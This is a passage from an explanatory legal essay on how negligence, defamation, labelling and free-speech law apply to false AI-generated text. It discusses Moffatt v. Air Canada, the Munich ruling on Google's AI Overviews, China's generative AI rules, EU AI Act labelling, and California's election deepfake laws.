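Neither defamation nor data protection law would help the migraine patient much, because a false statement about loravexine isn't about a person. Negligence law could help. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia applied it to a chatbot.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount afterwards, but Air Canada refused to give it.

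The tribunal found that Air Canada had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and had not shown that it did so. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

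The decision doesn't bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the reasoning depends on the airline's relationship with its customer and on reasonable reliance that caused a loss, rather than on the technology. The duty is therefore much narrower than the general duty to tell the truth that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A patient who put off a treatment because of a chatbot would need to show that the delay had made their condition worse, which is much harder to prove than the price of a ticket.

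### Google's own words

The Munich Regional Court went further in LG München I (2026), which concerned AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. When someone searched for the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and unexpected bills. It had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. It relied on a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

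The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. A list of search results shows what other people have written, but the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The 2013 ruling on autocomplete had required Google to act once it knew of a problem with a suggested search. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggested search because it answers the user's question. They also noted that the victims of an invented claim would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no other website had made it.

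Google argued that sensible users know they must check AI answers and can do so through the links. The judges compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The overview was complete in itself and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everybody had to check every link.

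That last point is a problem for any company that relies on disclaimers. People use a chatbot or an overview so they don't have to read the sources. If they took seriously a warning not to believe the answer without checking it, they would lose most of their reason for asking.

The ruling is limited in scope. It is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and it awards no damages. The publishers also lost part of their claim. The court did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice in February and Google had not compared the text with its sources.

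The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's defence that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, but in this case the court found claims that the linked pages didn't contain. Google also invoked its freedom of expression. The judges gave this less weight than they would have given a person's opinion, because an algorithm produced the overview and it didn't express anyone's conviction. Google plans to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

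## Laws on false or generated political and public-interest text

Defamation law protects people's reputations and consumer law protects buyers, so an invented claim about a war, a tax or a vaccine can mislead millions of people without giving any of them grounds to sue. China first proposed to close this gap by requiring generated content to be true, then adopted a weaker requirement. The European Union requires publishers to label some generated text, whether or not it is true. In the United States, courts have mostly stopped states from punishing political falsehoods that cause no harm more specific than misleading the public.

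### China's draft rule that output must be true

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", according to DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). It also listed false information, obscenity and subversion of state power as prohibited content.

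The draft came close to imposing a pure truthfulness duty. It had no exception for fiction, satire or arguments written on request, so a literal reading would have stopped a chatbot from writing the crooked executive's speech about loravexine. Evans and colleagues would penalise only falsehoods that a system could feasibly have recognised, but the draft had no such limit. The regulator may not have intended to ban novels, but a company's lawyers had only the wording to go by.

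The draft treated the company offering a service as the producer of any text its model generated. If a user reported output that broke the rules, the company had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model to prevent it from generating the same thing again. The rules also covered research and development, so they would have applied to a laboratory that built a deceptive model to study it.

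A developer could have complied in full only if its model generated very little text. If every company was breaking the rule, the regulator could choose which ones to punish.

### What the final Chinese rules require

Seven government bodies issued the final version on 13 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. It is much softer on accuracy.

| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
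| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden falsehoods | False information | "False and harmful" information that other laws prohibit |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is truthful and accurate | Providers must take measures to make it more so |
| Scope | Research, development and public services | Public services only |
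| After a violation | Retraining within three months | Prompt removal, retraining and a report to the regulator |

The accuracy duty depends on the type of service, so it is context-sensitive, at least as written. A medical chatbot should presumably do more to avoid errors than a story generator. But Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, point out that the rules leave "accuracy and reliability" open to interpretation. In Kaplow's terms, the regulator replaced a rule that was impossible to follow with a vague standard.

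Zou and Zhang attribute the narrower scope and lighter duties to feedback during the public consultation, and more broadly to the government's wish to develop the industry as well as control it. They cite the legal scholar Liming Wang, who considered falling behind technologically a greater danger to China than the other risks of AI. These reasons apply to the rules as a whole. Nobody could have obeyed the draft's accuracy clause, which was probably reason enough to change it.

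The regulator kept more power than one might infer from the table. Officials still decide what is false and harmful, and the same article still requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers remain liable as producers of the content. Services that could sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the regulator and, in some cases, pass a security assessment. These rules give companies a strong reason to make their models avoid all political questions, including those the models could answer correctly. Zou and Zhang add that the rules give users no way to appeal if a provider wrongly cuts them off.

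### China's labels

China has since added a duty to label generated content, whether or not it is true. Zou and Zhang describe a September 2024 draft that required both a visible label and a hidden one that software can read. The final labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also require both. On generated text, the visible label can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. Platforms check for the hidden label and mark posts accordingly, and they also mark posts they only suspect are generated. People who post generated content have to declare it.

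A provider may give a user an unlabelled copy on request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. A novelist can get an unlabelled manuscript this way but must still declare that the text is AI-generated when posting it online.

These labels are much easier to administer than a truth requirement, but Altay and Gilardi's experiments suggest that they won't help readers tell true text from false.

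### The European test for published text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure for generated text on public affairs since 2 August 2026. The EU never proposed that all generated text must be true. Li and colleagues note that data protection authorities in Belgium, Sweden and elsewhere treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination, but these authorities get their power from personal data laws.

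It falls on "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. The guidelines of the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, explain when a deployer must label a text. In practice, a publisher has to ask five questions:

1. Did AI generate or manipulate the text?
2. Is the text published, so that a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it? An internal memo or a small private chat group doesn't count.
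3. Does it aim to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts?
4. Is the subject a matter of public interest? The guidelines interpret this broadly, and include politics, public health, consumer safety, science and culture.
5. Has a person reviewed the content, or an editor controlled it, and does someone hold editorial responsibility for publishing it?

The publisher must add a label if the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no, unless the law authorises the use for fighting crime. The table applies the test to several texts, some from the guidelines.

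| Text | Label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article that AI drafted and an editor fact-checked | No | The editor reviewed it and the newspaper is responsible for it |
| The same article, published without review | Yes | Nobody checked it |
| Articles on EU policy, on a site that posts generated text unread | Yes | Nobody checked them |
| Fantasy novel | No | It isn't meant to inform the public about a matter of public interest |
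| Self-published book on climate change that nobody reviewed | Yes | It informs readers about a public matter |
| A chatbot's answer to the migraine patient | No | Only the patient can read it |
| Unreviewed advertisement saying that loravexine prevents migraines | Probably | The guidelines exclude ordinary advertisements, but not health claims |

Another part of Article 50 gives the patient some protection by requiring the chatbot's maker to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI. But the answer about loravexine does not need its own label, even though it could do more harm than many newspaper articles.

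For the review to count, somebody with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system check the article isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The publisher must also make the responsible person's or company's contact details easy to find.

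Whether Article 50(4) requires a label therefore depends partly on what happened before publication. The newspaper and the unreviewed site could print the same false sentence, and only the site would have to add a label. This is sensible if editors catch errors that nobody else would. It also gives publishers a useful incentive to pay someone to check their articles, since they can then avoid a label that makes readers doubt accurate ones.

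The incentive is weaker if publishers can pretend to have checked. The EU's code of practice asks publishers without established editorial procedures to describe their review process and who carries it out, but it doesn't require them to record each review. An authority that suspects an editor of approving fifty articles an hour may therefore have little evidence to examine. Genuine review also misses errors. Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained invented references, although several people had presumably read it before publication.

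### Satire in writing and on video

The AI Act has a special rule for satirical deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as a realistic but false image, recording or video. If the work is evidently satirical or fictional, its maker must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in accompanying notes. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. If a deepfake is partly creative and partly informative, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

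The part of Article 50(4) about text has no equivalent clause. A fantasy novel falls outside it, but the spoof news item about a real health minister promoting loravexine is less clear, because it expresses an opinion about a politician and the guidelines count opinions as information. A cautious website would label the spoof or have an editor review it. Fact-checking doesn't suit a spoof well, but an editor could confirm that its invented details are recognisable as inventions.

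### The code of practice and the start date

The European Commission (2026) published the final code of practice on 10 June. It is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to use a label whose main element is the letters "AI", placed, for example, near the headline or at the top of the text. According to the code, the label is meant to tell readers only that AI produced or altered the content, not whether the content is trustworthy.

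About 190 organisations had signed the code by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate.

A law amending the AI Act gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to build machine-readable marks into generated content. It did not change the start date for labelling published text. Model-written text published after 2 August needs a label even if it was generated earlier, but articles already online by then do not.

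Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities handle most enforcement. After four months, it is too early to tell how many publishers comply.

Covert propagandists are unlikely to comply with a duty to disclose that text is AI-generated. The Russian campaign that published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin depended on readers not knowing where the text came from, and its operators were already hiding from the authorities. The duty might have more effect on a European news site that accepted such an article without reading it closely, because the authorities can find the site and it has something to lose. The duty doesn't apply to private individuals who post generated rumours, or to falsehoods that people write themselves.

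### Why American law protects some lies

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water board in California, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. The claim was false, and a federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made it a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three.

Six justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Four of them reasoned that if the government could punish a lie about winning a medal, nothing in principle would stop it from compiling a list of subjects on which false statements were crimes. They suggested a public database of medal winners as a less restrictive remedy. The other two, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, thought Congress could achieve much the same aim with a narrower law.

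False statements can still be illegal when they cause, or are part of, a recognised harm. Fraud requires someone to rely on the lie and suffer a loss, defamation damages a reputation, perjury corrupts a trial, and pretending to speak for the government undermines its authority. Breyer observed that such laws usually require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims or apply only where harm is especially likely. He added that false statements can be useful, for example to spare someone embarrassment, and that prosecutions over political speech are particularly dangerous because they can change the result of an election.

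Under this approach, someone who uses the invented loravexine trial to sell pills commits fraud. A person who posts it on a forum for no gain might well be protected, even though a patient could believe it. Congress responded to *Alvarez* in 2013 by replacing a near-blanket restriction on lying about medals with one that applies when the purpose is to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

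The ruling is open to dispute. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that it would be another step to say lies have the same protection as true speech. He thought some courts might treat deepfakes differently.

### California's election deepfake laws

California tested that possibility in September 2024 with two laws. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", had published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that imitated her voice. He challenged both laws, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee, Elon Musk's company X and others joined the litigation.

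The first law, AB 2839, prohibited "materially deceptive" audio or visual media about elections. It covered realistic fakes that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said, if the fakes were likely to harm the candidates' reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in the result. The ban applied for 120 days before an election, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anyone who received such a fake could sue, including for damages.

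California's law let satirists publish a digitally manipulated video if they labelled it as such, but the lettering had to be as large as the largest text in the video. When Judge John Mendez first blocked most of the law in October 2024, he remarked that a label of that size would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez later concluded the law both censored and compelled speech.

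Mendez struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts that deepfakes threaten elections. It mentions the automated calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice like President Biden's told people not to vote. California therefore had a compelling reason to act. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and this one had several faults:

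- It applied to fakes that could harm a candidate but not to equally deceptive ones that flattered a candidate. That favours one viewpoint over another.
- Candidates and broadcasters could publish deceptive material with a disclaimer, while most other people could not.
- It required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Fraud requires reliance and actual injury, and defamation law lets only the injured person sue.
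- Almost anyone could bring a case, which would encourage malicious suits against people who had said nothing unlawful.

Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive a court challenge. California could punish false speech that actually causes voter intimidation or interference, allow only candidates harmed by unprotected falsehoods to sue, or ban false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also pay for public education about AI.

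The state's expert argued that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, already countered deepfakes at scale. That reply shows that corrections are possible, but not that they arrive before polling day. California lost on this point because it had to prove that less restrictive methods would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would.

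The other law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down for a different reason, finding it incompatible with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. According to Legal Newsline, he did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

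California appealed, and in March 2026 X's law firm, Cahill, announced its brief on AB 2655 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Cahill, 2026). If California wins on Section 230, a court will still have to consider the free speech arguments, and the win wouldn't revive AB 2839. According to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), the order on AB 2839 for now prevents the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs. Other Californians can cite the ruling as persuasive authority, but it doesn't bind other judges.

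### How far these rulings apply to text

Neither California law was aimed at written articles, so Mendez did not rule on generated text. AB 2839 covered audio or visual media that looked like an authentic record, so it would not have applied to a wholly false chatbot-written leaflet about a candidate.

Most of the reasoning about AB 2839 also applies to text, because the objections to favouring one viewpoint, letting strangers sue and punishing speech before it does harm are the same for a paragraph as for a video. *Alvarez* was about spoken words. A ban on false political text would probably be even harder to defend than a ban on deepfakes, because a deepfake resembles forged evidence, while a false sentence about a politician is the ordinary kind of lie that the Supreme Court has been reluctant to let governments punish.

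Fabricated quotations and documents are a partial exception. An invented transcript of a candidate's phone call is also presented as a record of a real event, and it could mislead a reader much as a cloned voice misleads a listener. If courts eventually allow narrow laws on deepfakes, the case for allowing similar laws on text would be strongest for these fabrications.

The ruling on AB 2655 applies only partly to text. Section 230 protects a platform that hosts a user's false article just as it protects one that hosts a fake video. Whether it also protects an AI company from liability for text its own model composed is a separate question. The Munich court found that an AI Overview was Google's own statement, and a judge might similarly distinguish composing text from hosting it.

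The labelling part of the judgment is harder to extend because Mendez was considering a label that would have ruined a joke. A small "AI" mark above an unreviewed news article, as in Europe, would burden its publisher much less. But it would still be compelled speech, so an American version of Article 50(4) would face a First Amendment challenge with an uncertain result.

### Acting before an election or after it

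Opponents of broad bans worry about disputes like an older one in Ohio, which involved plain text. The state had made it a crime to publish certain false statements about candidates. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard saying that Congressman Steve Driehaus had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, a disputed description of his vote for President Obama's health care law. Driehaus complained to the state's election commission, and his lawyer threatened the billboard's owner, who refused to put the message up. A panel of the commission found probable cause to pursue the complaint shortly before the election. Driehaus lost his seat and dropped the complaint, and a federal appeals court struck down the Ohio law in 2016.

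The billboard never appeared, although the commission had not ruled that its message was false. A broad law can therefore suppress speech without a conviction, and politicians under attack are best placed to use it. The description of the vote was also the kind of claim that Evans and colleagues would let a system make only if it mentioned the disagreement. An official who ruled the claim true or false would have taken a side in the campaign.

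The opposite worry is that narrow laws provide a remedy too late. Suppose that two days before an election, someone publishes a generated article falsely claiming that a candidate took a free holiday from the maker of loravexine. The candidate can sue for defamation in the United States, but must prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or was reckless about its truth, as Starbuck must in his suit against Google. A judgment might come two years after the vote, and damages wouldn't change the result. The publisher may also be abroad or impossible to identify.

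Under the Chinese rules, a company that found its model producing the article would have to stop it, retrain the model and report the incident. These rules work quickly, but officials could also use them against an article about a holiday that really took place. The European rule falls between these positions by requiring a label when the article appears, without anyone having to prove it false. This avoids both the delay and the official verdict, but readers must still work out for themselves whether the candidate took the holiday.

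Lies about voting procedures are easier to deal with. A text message that gives the wrong election date can keep people from voting, and an official can check the date in seconds. The correct answer doesn't depend on politics, and satirists seldom need to send out realistic but false polling addresses. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law limited to such messages could be enforced before the polls close, but it wouldn't cover the invented holiday.
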